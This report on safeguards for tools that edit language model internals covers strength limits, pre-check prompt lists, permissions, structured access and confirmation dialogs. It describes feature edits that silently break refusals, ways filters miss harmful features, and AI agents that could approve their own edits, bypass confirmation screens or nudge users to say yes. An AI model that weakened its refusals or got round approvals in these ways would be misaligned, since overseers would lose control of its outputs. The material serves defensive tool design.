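Goodfire's pirate-speech test shows how an edit can do damage before it looks excessive. Goodfire asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while gradually turning up a feature for talking like a pirate. Claude gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100 for being both coherent and in the right style.

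| Setting | What the answer was like |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | A few elements of pirate speech |
| 0.5 | The style shifts fully and the score rises steeply |
| 0.6 | Most facts are right, but not the galaxy's size |
| 1.0 | Many facts are wrong, with some figures turned into knots |
| 1.4 | Every factual claim is wrong, but the score is still high |

The numbers are settings in Goodfire's API, not values of c. The test used one feature and one question, so the thresholds may not apply to others. Claude gave high marks to an answer with no correct facts because its instructions didn't include checking them. Goodfire suggests scoring accuracy separately. That advice applies to any tool that relies on an automated judge, because the judge scores only what its instructions cover.

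*The Eiffel Tower Llama* reports an experiment that increased the strength of a single feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B over 50 prompts. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on mentioning the Eiffel Tower, following the instruction and fluency. Low strengths had no effect. The model began to mention the tower at about half the length of a typical activation (c ≈ 0.5), and its fluency started to fall around the same point. At slightly higher strengths, it stopped mentioning the tower and repeated the letter E.

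The best setting was still a poor compromise, scoring 0.78 for fluency on a larger set of 400 prompts, while an unedited model simply instructed to mention the tower scored 1.55. The right strength also varied with the question. When asked who it was, the model answered well at a coefficient of 8, describing itself as a large metal structure, but produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory predicts this variation, because the strength at which a token becomes most likely depends on the text before it. A fixed limit will therefore be too strict for some prompts and too loose for others.

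The effect of a stronger edit also depends on the kind of concept being edited. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), most character traits were strongest at low to moderate coefficients and faded at higher ones, while coherence fell steadily. A few formatting or style traits came through better with stronger edits. Letting software choose the settings doesn't help much. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, an independent test of Goodfire's Auto Steer, found that the tool had serious difficulty keeping text coherent.

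The main early attempt to find a safe range was Anthropic's October 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model is long out of date, but the design of the evaluation is still useful. Anthropic steered 29 features related to social bias and political views, each at nine strengths between −20 and 20, a range it called arbitrary. The model did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, at strengths between −5 and 5, and much worse beyond that. The same range held for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers.

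Within that range, which Anthropic called the "sweet spot", the model kept its general knowledge, but edits still had side effects. Moving a feature for awareness of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Editing a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22 points, whereas editing a feature about immigration itself changed it by only about 4. Other edits were beneficial. Setting a feature for considering multiple perspectives to 5 cut the age bias score by 17%.

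### Why strength is a poor trigger on its own

Capability tests can also miss broken refusals. Korznikov and colleagues found that at an edit strength of c = 0.75, most SAE features broke at least one refusal. At that strength, Llama 3.1 8B lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MMLU, so a limit based on MMLU would have allowed all of those edits.

Lowering the limit is not a good solution, because a limit low enough to rule out side effects might also rule out most useful edits. The Eiffel Tower feature, for example, needed c ≈ 0.5 to have any visible effect. Multiple-choice tests probably make moderate edits look safer than they are, because the model has to produce only one correct letter. In a long answer, each mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues from.

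Reversing an edit's sign also leaves its relative strength unchanged. According to *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), a direction that improves safety may increase unsafe behaviour when applied with the opposite sign. Testing a feature at +0.5 therefore reveals little about its effect at −0.5, so a tool should treat the two as different edits.

A limit on edit strength is still worth having because it is easy to add, prevents the nonsense that very strong edits produce, and catches typing errors such as 80 instead of 8. The limit should apply to the combined edit and be set separately for each model and layer, either in units of c or as a measured change in the output. To detect risk, however, a tool has to observe how the edited model behaves.

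### Checking behaviour on fixed prompts

A behavioural pre-check runs the edited model on a fixed list of prompts before the edit goes live and compares its answers with those of the unedited model. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle in a much larger evaluation, with 17 datasets covering seven aspects of safety, including harmful answers, bias, hallucination and reasoning. That would suit a developer preparing to release a product, but an interactive tool needs a short list of prompts because users won't wait for 17 datasets to run after each edit.

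The list should include harmful requests, to check that the model still refuses them, and harmless ones, to check that it still answers them. Li and colleagues found trait vectors that strengthened refusals of both. Some of the harmful requests should use published jailbreak templates, because the largest changes in that study appeared only with a template. The list should also include a few questions with known answers, to detect the pirate problem.

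A short list will miss things, and simple arithmetic shows how often. Suppose an edit breaks K of 100 harmful prompts, and the tool tests n of the 100, chosen at random. The edit passes if none of the K is among them. For K = 5 and n = 20, the probability is

(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

Each fraction is the chance that the next broken prompt is also among the 80 that the tool doesn't test.

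| Prompts tested | Edit breaks 1 in 100 | Edit breaks 5 in 100 | Edit breaks 10 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | missed 90% of the time | 58% | 33% |
| 20 | 80% | 32% | 10% |
| 50 | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% |

A check with 20 prompts usually catches very damaging edits but often misses slightly damaging ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment, 464 of the 1,000 features broke between one and four prompts. Each would have had a 40% to 80% chance of passing the check, so about 190 to 370 would have passed.

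Testing all 100 prompts removes this error but leaves another, because the 100 are only a sample of what people might ask. If an edit passes all of them, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 20 prompts without a failure, it could be as high as 14%. These figures assume that the prompts resemble the requests the model will get, but people trying to misuse a model choose their requests more carefully.

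If the automated judge wrongly marks 1% of safe answers as harmful, and one marked answer is enough to fail an edit, about 18% of harmless edits will fail a 20-prompt check. The tool could run a failed prompt again or show the answer to a person before counting the failure.

Counting how many of the 20 prompts the model stops refusing misses edits that only bring it close to answering. Xiong and colleagues found that edits change the first few tokens of a reply the most, so a tool could compare the probability that the reply begins as a refusal with and without the edit. If that probability fell from 99% to 70% across the 20 prompts, it would be a warning even if the model still refused every one. This check would also be faster, because the model would not have to write full answers. It is a design suggestion that would need testing against full answers before anyone relied on it.

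The tool has to check the exact combination of edits that the user wants to apply. Checking each feature separately in advance is not enough, and there are too many combinations to check them all, since 1,000 features form almost 500,000 pairs even at a single strength. Goodfire's Ember also allowed conditional edits, such as one that applies only when the model is talking like a pirate. That edit will pass any check whose prompts never trigger the condition, so the tool should force the condition to be true during the test.

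A fixed list of test prompts makes edits comparable, but anyone who knows the prompts can adjust an edit until it passes. A tool could keep half of the list constant and draw the other half from a larger private collection each time.

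## Who should be allowed to make which edits?

A behavioural check can show that an edit weakens a model's refusals, but not whether that is a problem. A red team, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses before criminals do, may need that edit, but it would be dangerous in a chatbot open to the public. So a tool has to account for who is making an edit and who will read the results, as well as what the edit does.

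### What a permission can cover

The simplest permission lets an account's owner do everything. A more detailed one sets several things separately. The numbers in this table are only examples.

| What the permission sets | A narrow setting | A broad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing | See which features are active | Change them |
| Model | One small open-weight model | Every model on the service |
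| Features | An approved list | Everything the SAE found |
| Custom vectors | None | Any vector the user uploads |
| Strength | Up to c = 0.25 | No limit |
| Number of requests | 50 a day | No limit |
| Who receives the output | Only the person editing | The public |

Some of these settings are useless without others. For example, removing a feature doesn't prevent its use if the service accepts custom vectors, because anyone who has a copy of the feature's direction can upload it under another name.

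Reading a model's internals is much safer than editing them because it leaves the model's answers unchanged, so a service can offer read access to far more people. Read access is also useful by itself. For example, someone with read-only access to a feature for violent crime can use it to detect violent text.

Permission to try an edit should not include permission to release it. An edit that weakens a model's refusals does little harm while one researcher sees the answers, but it does much more once thousands of customers use the model. Releasing an edit might therefore need a second person's approval.

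It is also safer for the service to check every request against the rights of the person sending it. Ember, Goodfire's former API, accepted edits that users had saved in a file. If a service like that checked permissions only when someone created the file, a user with broad rights could pass it to a colleague with narrow rights, who could then apply edits they weren't allowed to make. Software that picks edits for a user, such as Ember's Auto Steer or the research agent in Silico, should have no more rights than that user.

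### Structured access

Much of the thinking behind such permissions comes from an older debate about whether developers should publish their AI models. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, pointed out that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Structured access lets people use the tool without giving them the file.

Shevlane's argument for it is that partial publication doesn't work. With facts such as medical records, an owner can reveal some and keep others private. With instructions for making something, no amount of information allows only the good uses. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with it unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

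A developer has more options if the model stays on its own servers. It can set use controls, which govern who may use the model and for what. Some are part of the model, such as its refusals, and others are procedures, such as vetting users, limiting their requests or closing their accounts. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3 sorted uses into those it generally considered safe, those it banned and those it judged case by case. OpenAI could also change these rules later, whereas nobody can recall a published model file. A second set of controls stops users from modifying or copying the model to get around the use controls.

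For an ordinary chatbot, the second set can be a flat ban on modification. An editing tool can't have such a ban, because its purpose is to modify the model. Since edits can also weaken refusals, the operator can count only on the permissions, request limits and filters that run outside the model, where no edit can reach them.

Shevlane foresaw some controlled modification. The developer could vet each proposed change on safety and ethical grounds, or researchers could submit a program that analyses the model, which the developer would run before returning only the results. Vetting would suit a company that wants one permanent change to a model, but it would be too slow for a researcher who tries 200 edits in an afternoon, so researchers need rules that software can apply without a person approving each edit.

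### The rules that existing tools apply

Ember had the most detailed access rules of the tools described here. Before releasing it, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also filtered users' messages and the model's replies. Safety researchers could email the company to ask for access to the removed features for study, and it judged each request individually.

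Goodfire removed about 30% of the features for Llama 3.1 8B and about 3.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures include dead features, so they don't show how many features the company considered harmful or whether the larger model had fewer of them. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which the SAEs had learned from the chat logs they were trained on.

Anthropic was more selective about who could use its steering API. The Decoder reported that testers would have to share their projects with the company and give feedback in return for access to a subset of Claude's features. The trial was for experiments only, the clearest example among these tools of a limit on who receives the output.

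Neuronpedia's rules are lighter. Visitors can steer only the models that the site has enabled for steering. At its limit of 240 requests an hour, testing 1,000 features against 100 harmful prompts would take more than 17 days. This slows a systematic search for damaging features but doesn't prevent a single harmful edit. Users must sign in to upload custom vectors, which lets Neuronpedia link each vector to an account but doesn't restrict what the vector may do.

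NDIF, the shared research service, restricts who can use it but not which edits they can make. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, its publicly funded machines are for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Get Started* is less strict, inviting readers to register for a free key and describing all the hosted models as "open for public use". Anyone planning a project from outside the United States should ask NDIF which rule applies.

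Silico, Goodfire's current product, relies on a contract and on monitoring. The *Silico Terms of Use* let a customer decide which of its employees and contractors may use the platform, and make the customer liable for everything they do on it. The terms restrict copying, reselling and reverse-engineering the platform, and unlawful use, but do not single out particular kinds of edit. Goodfire may suspend a customer or a single user whose activity poses a security, legal or operational risk.

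Goodfire also has a certificate from an independent security audit, as it reported in *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*. This type of audit examines how a company protects its systems and its customers' data, so it isn't evidence that customers' edits are safe.

Dan Balsam, Goodfire's technology chief, said in a 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution that the company adds its own safeguards to those of the OpenAI and Anthropic models on its platform. Goodfire's safeguards include language models that assess what users are doing and monitors that read a model's activations. Balsam declined to explain them fully because that would make them easier to evade. Anyone who wants to research cyberattacks has to talk to the company first.

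Balsam also gave a rule for edits that depends on the model. He has no objection if a user removes the refusal direction from a small Qwen model, because nobody will come to harm. He would not want to let users strip the safeguards from a highly capable agent with trillions of parameters, especially on a platform that gives agents access to clusters of processors. This seems right, and it is better than a rule based on the edit alone, because the harm from removing refusals depends on what the model can do, and a small model often can't do much. Balsam thinks the difficult part is deciding when to apply safeguards without blocking legitimate research, and he admitted he had no easy answer.

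### What feature filtering achieves

Filtering out features with harmful labels is not enough, because features with harmless labels can also have harmful effects. Korznikov and colleagues weakened a model's refusals with a "brand identity" feature that was available in Goodfire's public API, so it had passed the filter. Some of the harmful answers also came through an API whose outputs Goodfire said it filtered.

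A company could instead filter features by what they do, removing any that break a refusal in tests. That would leave very little to offer, because about four fifths of the features in that experiment broke at least one. A looser rule that allowed up to four broken refusals in 100 would still remove about a third, and the remaining features could do more damage when combined.

Filtering by label is still worth doing. Without a filter, someone could have searched Ember for a feature about violent crime and turned it up within seconds. With the filter, they would have to find another feature that happens to have the same effect, which takes time and many requests, and those requests are easier to notice than a single edit. Filtering also keeps ordinary users from coming across graphic material by accident, and the company has to do it only once for each SAE.

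Leaving harmful features off the list mainly hinders people who want to make a model safer. A developer whose chatbot describes crimes too vividly can't turn down a feature that isn't listed, and a researcher can't use it as a detector. A better filter would leave harmful features readable and block only the edits that turn them up. Developers would still need to test edits that turn them down, since those can have side effects too.

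### Least privilege

Least privilege is a general rule in computer security that each user or program should get only the access its task requires. Under this rule, someone studying how a model imitates pirates would get write access to a few style features in one model, at moderate strengths, until the project ends. If someone steals the account or the researcher makes a mistake, the resulting edits stay within those limits. They may still do serious damage, because editing a style feature can weaken the model's refusals, so narrow permissions don't replace testing.

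*No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to the model itself. A typical service gives every user the same model with all its abilities, then tries to block bad answers. The paper instead proposes limiting which internal calculations each request can use. A monitor collects signals, such as the content of the prompt. An allocator uses these signals, and possibly the user's role, to choose a privilege level. An enforcer applies that level inside the model.

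The enforcer works on the model's weight matrices, the tables of numbers by which a layer multiplies its input. Each matrix W is replaced by a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order, of which the model uses only the first g:

W(g) = b₁a₁ + b₂a₂ + … + b_g a_g

Each a is a row of numbers and each b is a column. A piece multiplies the input by its a to get a single number, then multiplies its b by that number and adds the result to the output. Suppose a layer has two pieces, with a₁ = (2, 0), b₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and b₂ = (0, 1), and the input is (3, 4). The first piece contributes (6, 0) and the second (0, 4). At g = 2 the layer uses both pieces and the output is (6, 4). At g = 1 it uses only the first and the output is (6, 0). Both outputs have two entries, so the next layer can process either one as usual, and raising g back to 2 restores the second piece's contribution.

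Removing parts of an ordinary model can ruin it, so Rauba and colleagues train the model further. At every training step, they run it at full privilege and at a random lower level so that it learns to work at both.

They tested this on small models. In Pythia-1B, which has a billion parameters, they lowered g on a task of checking whether brackets were balanced. Accuracy fell first on the hardest examples, while the model still handled easy ones at moderate levels of g. An allocator could therefore start with a low g and raise it only when the model was unsure. This reduced the average privilege but meant running the model more than once on hard examples. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, half that size, they found settings that reduced accuracy on chemistry questions, or on chemistry and biology together, with little or no loss in other subjects.

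This suggests that an editing service could suppress a model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry and then give researchers broad freedom to edit the model, though nobody seems to have tested the idea. If an edit broke the model's refusals, the model would have less harmful knowledge to reveal. The service would have to prevent researchers from editing the component that enforces this restriction, because someone who can change any layer might also be able to undo the suppression.

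The idea is far from a working safeguard. The largest model on NDIF has about 800 times as many parameters as the one in the chemistry test. Rauba and colleagues warn that suppressed abilities may be recoverable through persistent prompting or further training, and that the approach depends on how well the allocator judges each request. They also point out that a company could use privilege levels for hidden censorship, or to give some groups of people a worse model than others.

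### The case for wide access

Strict permissions can also make AI less safe by keeping out the people who look for faults, as Bau (2024) argues in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight*. Commercial services usually let outsiders only send and receive text, so independent researchers can't check how the largest models work, and society will be less prepared when new problems appear. Bau cites *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* by Casper and colleagues (2024) for the kinds of safety research that this rules out.

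An auditor needs to change a model's internals as well as read them. Suppose a feature for recognising tests is active whenever a model behaves well in a safety evaluation. This could be a coincidence, but if the auditor turns the feature down and the model starts to misbehave, there is good reason to think the earlier results were misleading. Red teams also need to make edits. Goodfire worked with the company Haize Labs on using feature steering to find weaknesses in models, and such work would be pointless if only harmless edits were allowed.

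Bau would rather have researchers examine and change models on a hosted service, without owning a copy, than have every developer publish its weights. After Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, people used it to make sexual abuse material, and the company had no practical way to withdraw the many copies. Bau helped to build the service he recommends, NDIF, but it does fit Shevlane's scheme well.

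Companies with closed models may fear that such a service would let users steal the weights a little at a time. Bau proposes limiting how much data users can download. A model with 405 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 810 gigabytes. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying it would take more than two years, which should be long enough for someone to notice. Most experiments need only a small amount of data, so the limit would have little effect on honest users.

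If a company chooses which researchers may edit its model, it can turn away those most likely to embarrass it. Shevlane accepts that structured access gives developers power, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, including a minimum level of access for outside researchers. He also doubts that publishing a model shares power equally, comparing it to the way anyone can buy handcuffs but not everyone has the power to make arrests.

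His second point is weaker for research than for surveillance or policing, because a small university group that gets access to a model's internals can do something it couldn't do before. For auditors at least, the better policy is probably to give broad rights to people whose identity and purpose the service has checked, under rules that the model's developer doesn't write alone.

### Do open-weight models make restrictions pointless?

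The most obvious objection to these permissions is that people can avoid them. A competent programmer can download a copy of Llama and edit it at home with NNsight, whatever the rules on Neuronpedia or NDIF.

For small models, the objection is largely correct. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, which fits on one good consumer graphics card. A service that made researchers apply for permission to edit such a model would mostly waste honest people's time.

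The argument is less convincing for large models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* offers a 405-billion-parameter Llama for remote editing. Just loading that model would fill at least six of the H200 processors that NDIF uses. Bau estimates that most academics can manage models of up to about 100 billion parameters. A hosted service therefore gives most of its users something they could not easily get elsewhere, and it can reasonably attach conditions.

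Groups with enough money can overcome this obstacle, however. Balsam's interviewer had heard in China that regulating services would be nearly enough, because an individual can't run a 2.8-trillion-parameter model like Kimi K3 at home. Balsam replied that organised groups would gladly pay a lot for such abilities, and that retraining one of these models for malicious use isn't very hard. Permissions on a public tool will stop few such groups.

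Access limits on hosted tools work better against people with less skill or determination. Many people who would move a slider in a web page would not rent a server and write code to make the same edit. Hosting also makes users accountable, since the service can connect an edit with an account and close the account if necessary, which nobody can do for a model on a private machine.

The risks have also grown since the first of these tools appeared. In 2024, Goodfire argued that publishing SAEs for the leading open-weight models would not meaningfully add to biological risks, because the models weren't capable enough. Two years later, Balsam described some models as cyber weapons and counted Kimi's hacking ability among the dangers, though he still thought open models did more good than harm because defenders need them too. A service that set its permissions for the models of 2024 should review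 those permissions whenever it adds a more capable model.

For closed models, the objection fails. Outsiders can't download Claude's weights, so they can edit its features only if Anthropic lets them.

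## When should a tool ask for confirmation, and does asking work?

Confirmation applies to an individual edit that the user has permission to make but might regret, such as one at an unusual strength. No published study seems to have tested confirmation in a tool that edits a model's internals, so the evidence comes from other fields, mainly web browsers and hospital infusion pumps. In those fields, asking people to confirm has worked well in some designs and hardly at all in others.

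### From a preview to a hard limit

| Safeguard | What happens before the edit takes effect | Mainly useful against |
|---|---|---|
| Preview | The tool shows an edited reply beside an unedited one | Edits that visibly spoil the answer |
| Warning | The user reads a message and decides whether to continue | Slips, and risks the user hadn't considered |
| Typed reason | The user writes down why the edit is needed | Thoughtless edits |
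| Delay | The user waits, for seconds or for hours | Hasty decisions |
| Second approver | Another person examines the edit and agrees to it | One person's bad judgement or bad intentions |
| Hard limit | The tool refuses the edit | Edits that nobody has a good reason to make |

Tools can combine confirmation with other safeguards. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (Kunkel and Doosthosseini, 2026) calls for a preview, explicit confirmation, an undo function and an audit log for every change a chat assistant makes to the app around it, such as renaming a conversation or deleting a saved memory. In the paper's prototype, the assistant can only propose a change. A card shows the item affected, with the old and new values where available, and the app makes the change once the user accepts. The user can undo it later, but only if the setting is still as the change left it,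 so that undoing an old change doesn't wipe out a newer one. The prototype has no visible audit log yet, and nobody has tested with users whether the cards prevent mistakes.

An editing tool could adopt this undo rule when several people share a set of edits. It would also need to offer to delete the replies the model wrote while the edit was active, because they remain in the model's input after the edit ends.

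A tool can also limit the harm from a bad decision by making it expire. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, gives the example of truck drivers who switch off their automatic braking when cars merge too close, and sometimes forget to switch it on again. He proposes a button that suspends the system for a set time, with a signal when it resumes. Similarly, a strong edit to a model could end after half an hour unless the user renewed it. This seems useful because it doesn't rely on people reading messages, though Herrmann acknowledges that researchers have not yet established empirically what such interfaces need.

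### What browser warnings achieved

Browsers warn users before opening a site that may be dangerous, and users can turn back or click through. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) counted how often users did each across more than 25 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome.

| Warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
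| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't verify the secure connection (SSL) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The malware and fake-site warnings were almost never wrong, while harmless sites with a faulty setup triggered many of the SSL warnings. People may have learned which warnings to believe, but that can't fully explain the results, because those for SSL warnings differed greatly between the two browsers.

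Repetition also seems to make warnings less effective. The most common SSL error in Chrome was also the one people clicked through most often (82% of the time) and most quickly. People clicked through 57% of warnings about expired certificates, which were less common. Akhawe and Felt interpret this as warning fatigue, meaning that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Nearly half of those who clicked through an SSL warning in Chrome did so within 1.5 seconds. People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the warnings.

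Extra clicks didn't help much. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning, and 84% of people who made the first two also made the third. Technical skill may not help either. Linux users clicked through Firefox's fake-site warnings 35% of the time, compared with 9% for Windows users. For Chrome's malware warning, though, Linux users were more cautious. Most people who use editing tools are technical, but a designer shouldn't assume that this makes them read warnings more carefully than the public does.

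Google then redesigned Chrome's SSL warning. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports a controlled experiment that tested the new version during people's ordinary browsing. People turned back 30.9% of the time with the old warning, 32.1% with simpler wording in the old layout, and 58.3% with the same simpler wording in a new layout. The new layout made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced". Several months after Google released it to everyone, the rate was still 61%, so novelty doesn't explain the improvement.

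People still didn't understand the danger. When Felt and colleagues asked in a survey what might happen to someone who ignored the warning, 49% chose the right one of two answers, about the same as guessing. With the old wording, 38% did. Felt and colleagues also estimate that extra steps make people turn back 2% to 15% more often, so extra clicks help, but much less than the layout does.

It is acceptable for a browser warning to persuade people to turn back without informing them, since turning back is usually the right choice. This is less acceptable in an editing tool, because a researcher who makes a strong edit on purpose often has a good reason, and a layout that steers everyone towards the safe button would mostly get in the way. The number of people who turn back is therefore a poor measure of success, and it would be better to count how many confirmed edits later caused a problem.

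### Infusion pumps with soft and hard limits

The closest parallel to a steering slider is the infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. A nurse enters the dose, and the pump's software compares it with the hospital's limits for that drug. The nurse can override a soft limit, but has to change the dose or cancel the infusion if the dose is beyond a hard limit.

*Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (Souza, Mourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps gave about one alert for every three infusions. Staff overrode 93% of the soft-limit alerts and 98% of those about a sudden change of rate.

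The study counts an alert as a "good catch" if staff then changed or stopped the infusion. Nobody can override a hard limit, so every hard-limit alert counted, whether or not the original dose would have harmed anyone. Hard limits account for 68% of good catches, but that share doesn't show that they work better than soft limits. Soft-limit alerts are more informative because staff can override them. About 80,600 of 1.26 million, or roughly one in 16, led to a change. That would be well worth the interruptions if the changes prevented serious overdoses, but the data don't show whether they did. All seven authors work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps.

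*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) examined about 370,000 infusion starts in a single intensive care unit for newborns. The hard limits blocked 160 attempts, some of them at 7 to 29 times the maximum dose. The researchers reviewed 20 of these and found that 15 were real discrepancies. The other five could have been nurses running the pump fast on purpose to fill its tubing. Staff overrode 79% of the alerts at the soft maximum, but they changed or cancelled 2,093 infusions after the rest.

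This unit had far fewer alerts than the larger study, about one for every 23 infusion starts, and staff overrode a smaller share of them. This is consistent with warning fatigue, although the patients, pumps and types of alert also differed.

If an editing tool asked for confirmation at the rate in the larger study, a researcher who tried 200 edits in an afternoon would get about 67 requests. At the rate in the newborn unit, the researcher would get about 9. Nine is tolerable, but by the sixtieth request the researcher will probably have stopped reading. Akhawe and Felt advise designers to estimate, before releasing a warning, how often it will appear.

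Alerts can also come in clusters. In one month, a single patient accounted for 75% of all the alerts in the newborn unit. An editing tool would produce a similar cluster if a user raised a slider in small steps and had to confirm each one. The tool could avoid this by testing the top of the range and a few points below it, then asking once for the whole range.

People also bypass limits that don't suit their work. In the newborn unit, 13% of infusion starts used a basic mode without dose limits, partly because the drug library lacked many of the fluids staff needed. If a web page asks for confirmation but the same company's API doesn't, users who find the questions annoying will write a script that uses the API. The server should apply the same limits to the web page and the API.

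### Where the comparison with edits fails

The main difference between dose limits and steering limits is that dose limits are based on known harm. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes how researchers tested the limits for a newborn unit against cases from the hospital's own reports of medication errors. They also found that a formula based on published research seemed to set suitable soft limits. Developers have no comparable evidence for steering. No collection of injury reports links a relative strength of 0.6 to any particular harm, so they have to set limits based on the quality of the output and a short list of test prompts. A soft limit of 0.4 might just as well be 0.3 or 0.5, so the interface shouldn't present it as if it were as well established as a medical dose limit.

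An edit can be harmful even at an ordinary strength, as the edit to the "brand identity" feature was. Strength is therefore a less reliable sign of danger for edits than the size of an overdose is for most drugs.

Confirmation only works on people who would rather avoid the harm. A nurse who sees a warning wants the patient to recover, and a person browsing the web wants to keep their passwords safe, but someone who edits a model to get harmful answers will press "confirm". Permissions and hard limits have to stop anyone who wants the harmful result.

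A researcher who gets nonsense from an edited model in a private experiment can switch the edit off and delete the reply, which is a reason to keep confirmation light in that setting. The effects of an edit released to the public can be harder to reverse, like those of a drug already given to a patient, because customers may act on a bad answer before anyone notices it.

### A slider with two limits

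Suppose a company offers a "formal writing" feature on a small model. At the edited layer, a typical activation has length 15 and the feature's vector has length 1, so a coefficient of 6 gives a relative strength of 6/15 = 0.4. In the company's tests, answers stay fluent up to 0.4 and turn into repetition at about 0.8, so it sets the soft limit at 0.4 and the hard limit at 0.8.

| Coefficient | Relative strength | What the tool does |
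|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0.30 | Applies the edit and shows an unedited reply beside the edited one |
| 8 | 0.53 | Runs the behavioural pre-check, then asks for confirmation |
| 80 | 5.33 | Refuses and displays the highest setting allowed |

The last row is probably a typing error. The table covers only positive settings, and negative ones need limits of their own.

Now suppose that a user moves the slider from 0.30 to 0.53, and the pre-check finds that the model has begun to answer some harmful requests. The confirmation message should read:

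> This edit made the model answer harmful requests.
>
> With "formal writing" at 0.53, the model answered 3 of 20 harmful test requests. Without the edit, it refused all 20. It still answered all 10 factual questions correctly.
>
> We ran no other tests, so the edit may have other effects.
>
> If you continue, the edit will apply only to your own session and will end in 30 minutes.
>
> [Keep 0.30] [Apply 0.53 for 30 minutes]

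The most important result comes first because many people will read only one line, and the full message is visible without clicking a "More information" link. The buttons name the two outcomes instead of using "OK" and "Cancel". If the tool has also tested 0.30, "Keep 0.30" should be the more prominent button because the check has found a real problem.

If the check finds nothing, the first line of the message should be "This edit is stronger than the usual limit", followed by "The model refused all 20 harmful test requests." It should never call the edit safe, because 20 refusals are too few to show that. The two buttons should look the same in this case, because the company has no evidence that the stronger setting is worse.

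The tool should ask the same question when a check fails, even if the edit is below the soft limit. It can remember the answer for the rest of the session so the user doesn't have to confirm the same edit twice. It should ask again if the user changes the model, layer, strength or combination of features.

Requiring a typed reason would add little in a private session. It is more useful when other people will use the edit, because they can see why someone went past the limit. Herrmann recommends recording reasons so that a team can review them and change the system if the same exception keeps coming up. If users pass a soft limit every day for good reasons and nothing goes wrong, the company should raise the limit.

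### Side effects that nobody has measured

A confirmation message can include only what the company knows. With "brand identity" at its default strength, a tool that checked only strength would not have asked for confirmation. If it had asked, the message could have shown just the feature's name and strength, and the user would reasonably have agreed. A preview wouldn't have helped either, because ordinary replies would have looked fine.

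A general warning shown with every edit, such as "Steering may weaken the model's safety training," is true but doesn't help users tell harmful features from the rest. Users will probably also click past it faster each time it appears.

Adding a second approver helps little when nobody has tested the edit, because both people lack the same information. Confirmation could also let the company shift blame by claiming that a user who clicked "Apply" accepted the danger, even though the user had no way of knowing about it. Even after a user confirms an untested edit, the company still has to either test it or keep its output away from the public.

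### Edits requested by AI agents

Some edits start with an AI agent, such as the one in Silico, rather than a person. If the agent can also press the confirm button, a soft limit has no effect on it.

Kunkel and Doosthosseini consider the similar problem of AI agents that can change their own settings. They treat a change of tone or length as fairly mild. They treat a change to the agent's permissions, or to the rules about who must approve its actions, as much more serious, and argue that an agent must never approve such a change itself. Edits to a model's internals are hard to sort this way, because an edit meant to change the model's tone may also weaken its refusals. The simplest rule is that an agent may request any edit its user is allowed to make but may never confirm one.

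The rule also has to hold when the agent can bypass the confirmation screen. Kunkel and Doosthosseini point out that an agent with general access to files or a command line can often do this by changing a setting directly. An agent that controls the user's web browser could press the confirmation button itself. The server should therefore accept confirmation only through a login that the agent can't use, for example on the user's phone.

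Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) reviewed 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They found that some let an agent approve its own actions, but that users' own rules about approval override this. They suggest that regulators could require such rules. They also warn that an agent might subtly nudge its user towards saying yes, and that a person assigned to watch an agent may not pay attention. For both reasons, the editing tool should generate the confirmation message from its own test results. The agent's explanation can appear below it, labelled as the agent's.

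An agent can request hundreds of edits in an hour, and nobody will read that many confirmation messages. The user could more realistically approve a plan. For example, the plan might allow up to 200 edits involving 12 named style features on one small model, at a combined relative strength of no more than 0.4, with results that only the user can see, until six o'clock. The tool would apply edits within the plan without asking and hold any others until the user decides. It should still stop the run if a pre-check fails.

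### Approval that can be bypassed

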